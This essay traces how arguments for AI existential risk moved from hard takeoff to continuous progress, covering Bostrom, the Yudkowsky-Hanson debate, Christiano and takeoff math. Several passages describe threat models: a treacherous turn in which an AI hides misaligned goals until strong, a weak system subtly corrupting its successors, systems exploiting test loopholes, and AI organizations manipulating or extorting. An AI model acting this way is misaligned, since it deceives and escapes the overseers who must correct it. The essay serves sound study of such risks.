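# Why arguments for AI risk moved away from hard takeoff

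## What changed in the argument and what might explain it

Arguments about AI risk hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as serious as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The best-known early versions, from about 2008 to 2014, assumed a hard takeoff (also called "fast takeoff" or "foom"), in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days to months. Between about 2014 and 2022, a growing number of writers on AI risk argued without this assumption. They expected continuous progress, with each system only somewhat better than the last, and reached much the same conclusion about the danger.

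Tom Adamczewski wrote one of the first systematic descriptions of the change, *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), while at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. He began with *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom traced the danger to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. He also relied on a discontinuity, a jump in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted, and concluded from both that an existential catastrophe was likely. The newer arguments kept some of these features and left out others. Adamczewski published the essay three months after writing it, without revisions and with a warning about "significant flaws", so it is more useful as an overview of positions than as a finished history.

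One of the main proposed causes of a discontinuity was an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI. In the classic statement of the idea, the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, which could do the same. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent early proponent of hard takeoff, had further reasons for expecting a discontinuity. But an intelligence explosion does not require one, because AI systems could speed up AI research a little at first and then more and more, with no system ever leaping ahead of the trend.

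### What the jump did in the older argument

According to Adamczewski, the discontinuity supported three claims in *Superintelligence*. One was that a single AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. If several laboratories have systems of similar ability and the leader is a few months ahead, a new system that is only slightly better will still have far less power than the rival systems and their users combined. But if the leader's new system is a large jump from its last, it will exceed everything else in the world before its rivals have time to respond, and its goals will determine what happens next.

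The jump also ruled out trial and error for solving the alignment problem. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and repairing it. This works if people survive the failures and if the lessons from one version apply to the next. A discontinuity threatens both conditions, because the last system before the jump is too weak to do serious harm and the first one after it may be too strong for anyone to switch off. Matthew Barnett concluded in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) that if a system suddenly becomes exceptionally competent after its release, its makers need to have gotten its values right the first time. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 essay on the web forum LessWrong, argued that schemes in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one would probably fail across a discontinuity too, because the supervisor would lag too far behind.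 Such schemes could still work in a very fast takeoff if it was continuous.

Lastly, the jump made a treacherous turn likely, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its overseers once it is strong. With or without a jump, a system whose goals differ from those of its designers has a reason to hide them for as long as the designers can modify it. But a commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* argued that if capabilities rise gradually, some systems will fail to hide their goals, or will attempt deception and fail, and people will presumably notice. A discontinuity skips the range of ability in which those failures would occur, so people lose that warning. Bostrom's catastrophe then follows fairly directly, since a misaligned system can pass its tests, become overwhelmingly strong before anyone learns from its mistakes, and meet no rival able to stop it.

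How much these claims depend on a jump is debatable, especially the claim about a decisive strategic advantage. Barnett pointed out that western European nations used industrial technology to conquer much of the world, even though the rifle had improved only a little each decade. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quoted a scenario in which the leading AI companies stop sharing their innovations but still benefit from public research. The front-runner's lead shrinks from one year to six months, but by then innovation is so fast that six months is like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. A takeover is possible here without a discontinuity, but something else, such as secrecy or a huge investment, has to create the gap that a big enough jump would create by itself.

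### The argument without a jump

Adamczewski credited the main alternative to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and to Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies trends in technology. Their argument kept the alignment problem but did not depend on a discontinuity. In their scenario, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which spread through the economy before anyone has solved the alignment problem. Each system pursues aims that differ somewhat from human ones. No single system ever dominates the rest, but AIs come to hold most of the power and intelligence, and human values gradually lose their influence over the future.

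The same commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* observed that what matters in this version is the gap between AIs and humans. A decisive strategic advantage depends instead on how far the most capable AI is ahead of the next most capable. Rivalry among AI systems would be a real safeguard against one system taking over, but it therefore protects people much less here, because all of the rivals may be misaligned.

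Adamczewski found that proponents of the newer case had also generally set it out in less detail than Bostrom had set out his, and that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided on whether the harm would count as an existential catastrophe. He discussed three further risks unrelated to alignment: people could misuse AI, AI could make war between great powers more likely, and competition could erode what people value. None of these relies crucially on a discontinuity, but he thought they were rarely existential in scale. The commenter added that it was unclear why these risks should be specific to AI, since any important technology might raise them.

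The gradual argument is open to an objection that didn't apply to the older one, which is that people would correct misalignment if it showed up early, in systems too weak to do great damage. Barnett thought early correction was promising. Developers could shut down a system when they noticed it optimizing for something they had not intended, and they could use slightly older AIs to monitor newer ones. He thought the remaining risk would look more like a bad product launch, such as that of Windows Vista, than like sudden world domination.

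Readers of *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* gave several reasons for doubt. One was that a misaligned system that cannot take over still mostly follows instructions, so it earns money. Each company that deploys one collects the revenue and adds a little to everybody's risk, until the combined power of the misaligned systems crosses a threshold that is hard to predict. One reader argued that a system too weak to win has no reason to rebel and might wait while subtly altering later systems to share its defects. Another worry was that finding a fault is easier than repairing it. A team whose systems keep failing tests may patch each failure without understanding the cause, and eventually a system finds a loophole in the tests.

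Barnett responded to the point about waiting by saying he expected failed defections before the first successful one, and that developers would learn from them, although he did not endorse this as a standard for safety. Another participant doubted that alignment would be the main obstacle, because understanding human values is hard but taking over the world is harder. An AI that could take over, this participant argued, would already contain the building blocks for understanding human values. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay was more pessimistic and imagined years or even decades of worsening accidents. In this scenario, some countries ban the research, others accelerate it in the hope that smarter systems will help with alignment, and the accidents grow until one of them is an existential catastrophe.

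The replies seem to answer the objection only in part. They explain how people might fail to correct early misalignment but don't show that people would fail, and neither side had measurements. Much of the reasoning is about commercial incentives, politics and the difficulty of fixing software, and a writer in 2008 could have made most of the same arguments.

### Fast but continuous

Continuous progress can be fast, but readers easily mistake it for slow progress, partly because many writers have called it "slow takeoff". Barnett gave the example of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks compete and one learns to produce realistic images. GANs went from producing poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. No project got far ahead of the others in that time. By Barnett's account, each paper made minor improvements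 on the last and used more computing power.

A growth equation shows how progress can be very fast without being discontinuous. Let *y* be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that capability feeds back into its own growth so that d*y*/d*t* = *ky*², where *k* is a positive constant. Starting from *y*₀, the solution is *y* = *y*₀ / (1 − *ky*₀*t*). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and *y* goes to infinity at the finite time *t* = 1/(*ky*₀). No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation can only describe growth before that time, but that growth follows one smooth trend without a jump. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* classed it as continuous but fast. A discontinuity would require a step in the curve or a sudden switch to a faster mode of growth.

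The essay also explained why continuous progress may bring powerful AI sooner. Before any AI can speed up research enormously, a weaker one can speed it up a little, so progress accelerates before AI reaches human level. If the underlying research is equally difficult in both cases, human-level AI therefore arrives earlier than it would through a late jump.

Someone can thus give up the discontinuity and still believe in an intelligence explosion. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated the sudden emergence of highly general AI from an "explosive aftermath" in which its capabilities then transform, and noted that people tended to assume the two hypotheses depended on each other. In an interview quoted in the LessWrong essay, Christiano said that alignment researchers roughly agreed that progress would already be very rapid by the time human-level AI existed.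 They disagreed mainly about what would happen before that point. The change to be explained is therefore fairly narrow, since many people lost confidence in an abrupt jump but still expected rapid change.

### Explanations for the shift and what each predicts

It looks suspicious when the reasons for a conclusion change but the conclusion doesn't. Richard Ngo, who distinguished at least six arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), called this a warning sign for motivated cognition, or reasoning to support a conclusion people already hold. Money was also at stake. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the case for working on AI had motivated millions of dollars in philanthropic spending and many career changes. Whether the suspicion is fair depends on why the arguments changed.

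One possible reason for the shift is new evidence from deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that came to dominate AI research after 2012. If researchers saw capabilities improve steadily as they added data and computing power, those who had expected a sudden jump had grounds to doubt it. If this evidence explains the shift, early proponents of hard takeoff should have revised their own views in response to particular results, and contrary results should have reversed those revisions.

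This prediction applies only to new evidence, meaning an observation that was unavailable before. A new argument relies on facts that were already known, so someone could have made it earlier. For example, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* used the history of guns to argue that a technology usually appears slightly earlier in a slightly worse form. Anyone could have made that argument in 2008. It might well change a proponent's mind, but the timing would have no particular connection with results in AI, and a later result would not obviously reverse the change.

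The arguments may also have shifted because new researchers joined the field. Suppose eight of the ten people in a small field expect a jump, then thirty more join, six of whom expect one. The share falls from 80% to 35% although nobody has changed their mind. This is called a composition effect, because the group's average view changes with its membership. If it drove the shift, early proponents should have kept their views, and the average should have moved as new people joined. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* proposed a variant in which the boundary of the group moved. In this version, there were surely people in 2010 who thought that misuse was the main risk from AI, and by 2019 more of them were "inside the fence". If so, the supposedly new views should appear in older writing by people whom the early community did not count as members.

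The shift may also reflect a wish to persuade. Writers addressing mainstream machine-learning researchers had a reason to leave out hard takeoff if those readers were likely to find it far-fetched. This need not be dishonest, since someone who expects a hard takeoff can still think the case for concern works without one. But if writers left it out to persuade, it should have disappeared first from texts for outsiders, and those texts should differ from what the writers believed in private. This prediction is the hardest to check, because there is little record of private beliefs beyond interviews, forecasts and informal discussions that later became public. Adamczewski remarked that it was not always clear which arguments actually motivated people in the field.

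Perhaps only the emphasis changed. The LessWrong essay took roughly this view, describing the shift as reduced confidence in a discontinuity, with the basic assumptions intact. It was responding to the philosopher William MacAskill, who had said that many of the most prominent people no longer pushed Bostrom's arguments. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), saw some drift "in some places" but considered his own version a statement of a core argument that had long motivated concern about misaligned AI. The old and new arguments are also hard to separate. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay noted that one early worry, whether an AI would keep its values while modifying itself, has nothing to do with sudden growth, while the supposedly recent worry about arms races assumes that a sudden gain would reward whoever moved first.

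If only the emphasis changed, early texts should already contain arguments that work without a jump, and people's private estimates of the probability of a jump should have changed little. Those estimates may never have been very high. Another commenter on the essay had the impression that many people motivated by the discontinuity argument thought a jump was less than 50% likely, perhaps much less, but still worth preparing for. Someone with that view could stop writing about hard takeoff with little or no change of opinion.

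These explanations can all be partly true, and they may have worked together. Deep learning results could have attracted researchers who had seen steady progress at first hand, which would have shifted the average view in the field without changing the early proponents' minds. Those recruits would also have had sceptical colleagues to persuade. The explanations are easiest to tell apart where they predict different things about the same person or date, as with the renewed interest in self-improvement after 2023. If evidence moves opinion, people who had put less weight on an intelligence explosion should put more on it once AI systems contribute substantially to AI research. If persuasion was the main cause, the idea should return to public texts when outside audiences become willing to hear it, whether or not the writers' own views have changed.

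## 2008 to 2014: why the first arguments expected a sudden jump

Most of the detailed early case for hard takeoff came from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. As late as 2020, 80,000 Hours said there was very little writing on existential accidents with AI apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. Yudkowsky, who worked at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended hard takeoff at length in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University.

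### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and by "local" he meant that one AI would pull far ahead of everything else. That AI would soon produce technology that humans would have needed decades to develop. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson summarized the claim as saying that a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement, with little ability at first, could become enormously powerful over something like a weekend.

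*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts as a book. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company keeps its improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

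The nearest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would make it better at building tools. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should be any different.

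Yudkowsky thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this feedback, along with the way past gains make new ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. A better mouse saves a programmer some time but doesn't improve the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own reasoning can use that better reasoning to make the next improvement. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the point about feedback, and he didn't see why past successes would help AIs more than they help human teams with tools.

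They also disagreed about how unequal the outcome would be. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as large differences in resources and a product whose quality depends on a few crucial design choices. Information leaks and shared standards narrow the gap by letting rivals copy whatever succeeds. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread with much less inequality, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

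Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI, because Yudkowsky meant feedback that improves the mind itself, and Engelbart's tools never changed how their users' minds worked. But Yudkowsky had no example of a machine that had improved itself this way. These exchanges depended on which historical precedent to use, and the AI systems of 2008 could hardly have settled that.

### Returns on thinking

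In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put the disagreement in terms that people could eventually check against evidence. He asked what return an AI gets when it invests thinking in becoming better at thinking. To show why the size of the return matters, he described the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

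Fermi's pile reached *k* = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An experimenter with only a graph of the pile's past output, and no theory of atoms, would have had no warning that it could grow that fast.

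Yudkowsky used *k* to label three positions, without claiming that AI resembles uranium. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement soon yields too little to sustain itself, and progress fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above 1, AIs gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. Hanson's alternative to hard takeoff was still very fast, since he had predicted that the economy would double in size every one to twelve months. If *k* is far above 1 and the AI can quickly use its gains to improve itself further, a single AI improves enormously without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

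Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting large returns came from human evolution. The fossil record doesn't suggest that natural selection needed much longer for each further improvement in the brains of human ancestors, even though it works through random mutation and has no foresight. Roughly steady pressure therefore seems to have produced steady gains. If the pressure came from the mind itself, it would grow as the mind improved. Growth would then be exponential if intelligence rose in proportion to the total effort put into it, and hyperbolic if it rose somewhat faster than that. Yudkowsky added that no human invention, from farming to computers, had ever produced this feedback, because people could not use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

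The jump in this argument comes from a threshold. A weak self-improving system finds a few small improvements, runs out of them and stops until humans help it. A somewhat stronger one keeps going and gets faster. Yudkowsky expected the border between these cases to be narrow, and he thought a system making slow, steady progress on the border would be moving towards the fast side anyway. He noted that all AIs at the time got stuck, as he would have predicted, but a sceptic who believed no AI would ever break through would have predicted the same thing.

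The evolutionary evidence is weak given how much the argument depends on it. All the most impressive gains come from one species, and Yudkowsky conceded that they were hard to quantify. He also thought that selection pressure had probably increased over the period, in which case constant gains could be consistent with diminishing returns. He was almost certain that the difficulty of improving an AI by engineering follows a different curve from that of improving a brain by natural selection.

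### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, reduced the question to a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online group that read Bostrom's book in 2014, summarized how he classified takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, by its duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but he could not rule out a slow one.

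He expected optimization power to rise in two stages. First, an AI that reaches human level attracts money and researchers. Later, the system reaches the "crossover", the point at which it does most of the work of improving itself, and each gain then adds to the effort behind the next.

Bostrom also thought recalcitrance might be low at about human level. Once developers have human-level software, they can buy more computers and run it faster or in many copies. The system can also absorb what people have already written. Bostrom imagined a remote descendant of systems such as Watson, the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. This descendant would understand text as well as a ten-year-old but read at machine speed, and within a few weeks it would master the contents of the Library of Congress. He called such unused reserves of hardware or written content an "overhang".

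The ratio is true by definition, so the conclusion depends on how optimization power and recalcitrance change. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, starting at 1, and let *R* be recalcitrance. Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power equals *I*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*R*.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Solution | *I* at *t* = 0.9 | *I* at *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
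| Constant: *R* = 1 | d*I*/d*t* = *I* | *I* = *e*ᵗ (exponential) | about 2.5 | about 2.7 |
| Falls as intelligence rises: *R* = 1/*I* | d*I*/d*t* = *I*² | *I* = 1/(1 − *t*) (hyperbolic) | 10 | infinite |
| Rises with intelligence: *R* = *I* | d*I*/d*t* = 1 | *I* = 1 + *t* (linear) | 1.9 | 2 |

The three cases look almost the same early on, with values of about 1.105, 1.111 and 1.1 at *t* = 0.1. By *t* = 1, one system has only doubled its intelligence and another's has become infinite. In general, if the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is proportional to *I* to the power *p*, growth is exponential when *p* = 1, hyperbolic when *p* is larger and slower than exponential when *p* is smaller. No human-level AI existed, so nobody had measured recalcitrance in one, and the equation alone could not show whether to expect an explosion or steady progress.

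Even the shape of the curve depends on the unit. Measuring intelligence by the logarithm of *I* would turn exponential growth into a straight line without any change in the machine. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* raised a similar problem. If one computer calculates square roots twice as fast as another but can forecast the weather only a fixed number of days further ahead, it is unclear whether the first is twice as intelligent or more intelligent by a constant amount.

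Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, criticized Bostrom for giving no units and showed that the explosion depends on how recalcitrance changes. In his version, optimization power is the system's own contribution plus a fixed contribution from outside researchers. Intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, but if recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, the rate of growth approaches a constant and there is no explosion. Benthall thought this plausible, because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for the rest.

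But he was wrong to say that Bostrom had not mentioned rising recalcitrance. Bostrom wrote that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance increased moderately, as long as optimization power grew fast enough. He also thought recalcitrance might rise again once developers had used up the easy improvements to the first brain emulations (computer copies of human brains). The difficulty remains, because the outcome then depends on whether optimization power or recalcitrance rises faster, and neither has been measured.

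Benthall then tried to show that recalcitrance is high for prediction, which he considered an essential part of intelligence. He modelled a system that uses data to update the probabilities of its hypotheses. Such a system can improve the accuracy of its calculations only until they are perfect, and its hardware limits its speed. It cannot intelligently choose better starting assumptions without data, and it has to interact with the outside world to get better data. These limits are real, but Benthall did not show that they lie near human ability, so a system might improve a lot before reaching them. He did not consider the argument decisive himself.

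*Superintelligence 6* questioned the other half of the ratio with an example about Google. If Google makes its search 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. An organization can therefore be very useful to itself and still be far from the crossover. The post also looked briefly at renewable energy and found that a steep rise in public funding in the early 1980s had surprisingly little effect on measures of technical progress.

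The objection to overhangs was simpler. A commenter on the post asked why a machine that could read at enormous speed would reach human level without already having read most of the internet. Free text and cheap computers would help a weak system too, so developers would probably use them on the way to human level, leaving little for a sudden jump. This argument was new, but it didn't depend on new evidence from deep learning, and readers of the book were making it in the year of publication.

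### The last key insight

An overhang can build up if something holds AI back while everything else it needs keeps improving. Bostrom's example was a single key insight that programmers take a long time to find. Once they find it, he wrote, the AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level".

Suppose that general intelligence needs ten components, and a system with only nine cannot reason generally. Researchers refine the nine for decades while computers become thousands of times faster, but general ability stays near zero. Adding the tenth component then makes all that progress usable at once. A small team could cause the jump, because it has to supply only one idea. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a similar description by Hanson, in which a small team with few resources finds one big innovation in AI software architecture.

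This picture depends on general ability being all or nothing. Garfinkel told 80,000 Hours that generality seems to be a matter of degree. If he is right, systems with most of the components would already be doing many kinds of work, and the last component would add less. Hanson's thousands of small insights support the same conclusion. Another comment on *Superintelligence 6* objected that a late key insight rarely transforms a large project and that the argument is not specific to intelligence. The same reasoning would predict a jump in almost any technology.

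Bostrom also quoted an argument from Yudkowsky that steady progress could look like a jump. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, a "village idiot" and Einstein are very close together, though people think of them as opposite ends. An AI moving steadily up this longer scale would seem stupid for years and might then shock observers by crossing the whole human range in about a month.

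### How firmly they asserted it

Readers later disagreed about how much the early case depended on a missing insight. In one online exchange, a participant took Bostrom and Yudkowsky to mean that some team would discover the final piece of "deep math", combine it with existing ideas and build an AI that quickly took over the world. Another participant had always read this as an illustration of how fast things could go, and thought that if one project got ahead, it would more likely be because the others had overlooked an opportunity or were lagging behind. The first participant then reread the takeoff chapters in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and was frustrated that they listed many possibilities without saying which future Bostrom considered typical. The second suggested that authors have little incentive to say, since readers punish failed predictions more than vague ones.

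Bostrom's text supports the complaint. He introduced the key insight with "if", and he concluded that it was difficult to predict how hard it would be to improve the algorithms of the first human-level AI. In his preface, he warned that many points in the book were probably wrong and said he had placed each "might" and "probably" deliberately. He did say that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. But a moderate takeoff can last for years, which is long enough to include some of the rapid, continuous growth that later writers expected.

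Yudkowsky was more definite in 2008, when he called a fast local increase likely. In 2013 he still leaned towards a single AI pulling ahead, but described several ways the process might start. Researchers might make a basic breakthrough, or a collection of self-modifying programs might start improving without levelling off. Someone with money might also run algorithms that "don't entirely fail to scale" on an unprecedented amount of computing power. Only the breakthrough resembles the deep-math picture. However the process started, the AI might take anywhere from seconds to years to become superintelligent.

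He was also unsure how capable an AI would have to be to set off an intelligence explosion. His median guess was well above a program that optimizes other programs, but below a very fast artificial equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave much less than a 50% chance that the next AI to combine search and intelligence in a new way would set off an explosion, but a much higher chance that some such system would do so over the coming decades.

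If AI improved steadily with more computing power, this would undermine the idea of one missing insight. It would not refute the argument from feedback, and Yudkowsky had listed greater computing power among the triggers. An early proponent could therefore accept such a result and still expect a hard takeoff. A participant in the online exchange recalled that Yudkowsky stopped talking about deep math some time after 2011 and was talking about large neural networks by about 2016. As far as this participant knew, Yudkowsky had never withdrawn his earlier writing on takeoff, so it is hard to say how much his view had changed.

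### Intended readers and the AI of the time

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky wrote mainly to win over machine-learning researchers. Bostrom said he had written for an earlier version of himself and admitted that this might be a narrow audience. Yudkowsky's 2013 report posed an open problem for people willing to turn their views on self-improvement into formal models. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said he had never had much hope of giving a random AI project that was about to destroy the world the results it needed to make its system safe. He agreed, somewhat hesitantly, that MIRI's work was also an attempt to attract the right community.

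So these authors had little reason to leave out ideas that working engineers would find far-fetched. If the persuasion explanation is right, hard takeoff should appear in texts like these. Its appearance is only weak support for that explanation, because writers who believed in hard takeoff and gave no thought to their audience would have included it too.

The AI systems they could point to were narrow. Besides Watson, Bostrom mentioned TextRunner, a University of Washington project that extracted information from 500 million web pages. Yudkowsky discussed chess programs and evolutionary algorithms that designed radio antennas. He thought AI was moving slowly but steadily up a scale from rocks through bacteria, spiders and lizards towards mice, while outsiders saw it as stuck below the village idiot. AI designs also differed so much that one project could make little use of another's code,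 which gave him another reason to expect one AI to pull ahead.

Yudkowsky had already changed his mind a little on this last point. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and Hanson had argued that AI designs would become more alike. Together, these had moved Yudkowsky "significantly" towards thinking that a takeoff spread across many AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

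## 2012 to 2018: deep learning results and the case for continuous progress

Deep learning became prominent as the arguments about AI risk began to change, so its results are the obvious place to look for new evidence. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a photograph-labelling competition. Its top five guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Most of its methods were old, and much of the gain came from a large collection of labelled photographs and fast graphics processors. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the version that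 had beaten Lee.

These programs showed that learning from data and practice could beat methods that depended on experts writing down what they knew. Their implications for takeoff were much less clear. AlexNet combined familiar techniques but produced an unusually large improvement, so it could be used to argue for either steady progress or jumps. People disagreed about the Go results in the same way.

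### Two readings of the Go results

In October 2017, within days of the AlphaGo Zero result, Yudkowsky published a post connecting it to his old debate with Hanson. In a later written discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argued that AlphaGo had added very little to existing AI technology and yet had broken the trend in Go performance. Only small technical steps separated AlphaGo from its predecessors, but playing strength had not risen smoothly from one to the next. In his view, gradual progress in ideas could therefore still produce a jump in results. He also remarked that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was.

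In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky later that month, Christiano said that Yudkowsky still seemed to be overestimating the size of the jump. He asked Yudkowsky to predict whether a graph of the strength of chess programs over time would show a noticeable jump when they started using neural networks to evaluate positions. Chess is a useful comparison because programmers had worked on it intensively for decades. If neural networks made a large difference in Go and a small one in chess, part of the Go result would reflect how much room for improvement earlier Go programmers had left.

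Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, considered a related claim in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as a human). The group had heard, but had not investigated, that AlphaZero, a version of the program that could learn several games, was a discontinuity in the ability to play many games with one system. It questioned whether anyone had put much effort into that ability before, since a sudden gain on a neglected measure is less surprising. It also thought that one jump among many areas of recent progress would be weak evidence about where to expect the next. But it conceded that it would think jumps around human-level AI more likely if recent AI progress did include a substantial jump on a measure people had already been trying to improve.

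The two sides disagreed partly about what to measure. Yudkowsky looked at ability at one task and asked whether the steps in technology predicted it. His critics cared more about measures that many people were already working to improve, because they expected that many people would likewise be working to improve AI before it became powerful.

Yudkowsky read the Go results as support for what he already believed. This weakens the explanation that new evidence caused the shift, because if deep learning results had changed the minds of early proponents, the change should be easiest to see in him. The results could still have persuaded others. But they supported continuous progress only when combined with a view about which measures matter, and that view didn't come from Go.

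### Powerful AI without a new theory of intelligence

In a November 2016 essay on AI alignment, Christiano considered the possibility that developers would build powerful AI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called such a system "prosaic AI". If developers can build prosaic AI, they might never have to wait for a last key insight of the kind Bostrom had described.

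Christiano thought the chance of prosaic AI was above 10%. He wrote that one lesson of the previous 30 years was that learning algorithms with lots of data and computing power could do surprisingly well compared with approaches that required understanding how to think. He expected developers to use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. This method can be very good at maximizing something a computer can measure, but he saw no way to use it to make a system carry out human wishes.

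His example was an automated organization trained by reinforcement learning to maximize profit. It might make and sell cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also learn to influence government policy or extort and manipulate other organizations. As long as such organizations are weak enough for the law to govern, they will probably benefit people even if they reinvest everything they earn. But as AI improves, they become much more powerful than their owners and the police. This could happen without any one organization leaping ahead of the others.

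People could agree to limit what AI systems may do on their own. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and if the systems were powerful enough, a small number of defectors could quickly overtake the honest majority. Christiano thought humanity could probably handle this, but he saw a significant risk that it wouldn't. He listed political tension, a large stock of unused hardware and surprisingly rapid progress among the things that would raise the risk, but his argument doesn't depend on progress being rapid.

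A reader of a later republication objected that a reward changes how a system thinks but need not become what the system wants, so well-chosen rewards might produce a mind that carries out human wishes. Christiano accepted that a system trained this way need not be trying to get reward, but replied that nobody knew how to choose rewards that would have the desired effect. He added that changing a system's thinking in unpredictable ways was far from having a method for making it do what people want.

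In the essay, Christiano also argued for starting work immediately. Researchers didn't know the details of future systems, such as how developers would arrange the networks, but he thought this was only a small disadvantage. Suppose there are several possible designs, each needing a different approach to alignment, and the most likely has a probability of one third. Someone who works on that design has a one-in-three chance of working on the right problem, so knowing the design in advance would make the effort at most three times as valuable. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano thought nobody had a rigorous argument for this, and that if it was true, people needed to know early because they would have to agree not to build such systems.

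The essay gives mixed support to the idea that new evidence caused the shift. Christiano wrote that prosaic AI "now seems possible", mainly because learning systems had succeeded. But he also guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to describe a concrete way AI might work, could easily have put 10 to 20% on the same group of methods, and 20 to 40% if asked what prosaic AI would look like. His own stated minimum in 2016 was no higher than that. On his account, recent successes made it harder to ignore a possibility that people could already have recognized in 1990.

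### A test for slow takeoff

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. One reader pointed out that this is trivially true if the intervals can overlap, because any year in which output doubles is part of a longer period in which it also doubles. The four-year interval therefore has to end before the one-year interval begins.

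The table gives two examples, with output starting at 1 in both.

| Year | Growth, first case | Output | Growth, second case | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.08 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.30 | 3% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.62 | 3% | 1.09 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.11 | 3% | 1.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 4.21 | 150% | 2.81 |

In the first case, output more than doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so takeoff counts as slow. In the second, output has grown by only 13% when it suddenly accelerates, so takeoff counts as fast. A four-year doubling needs average growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

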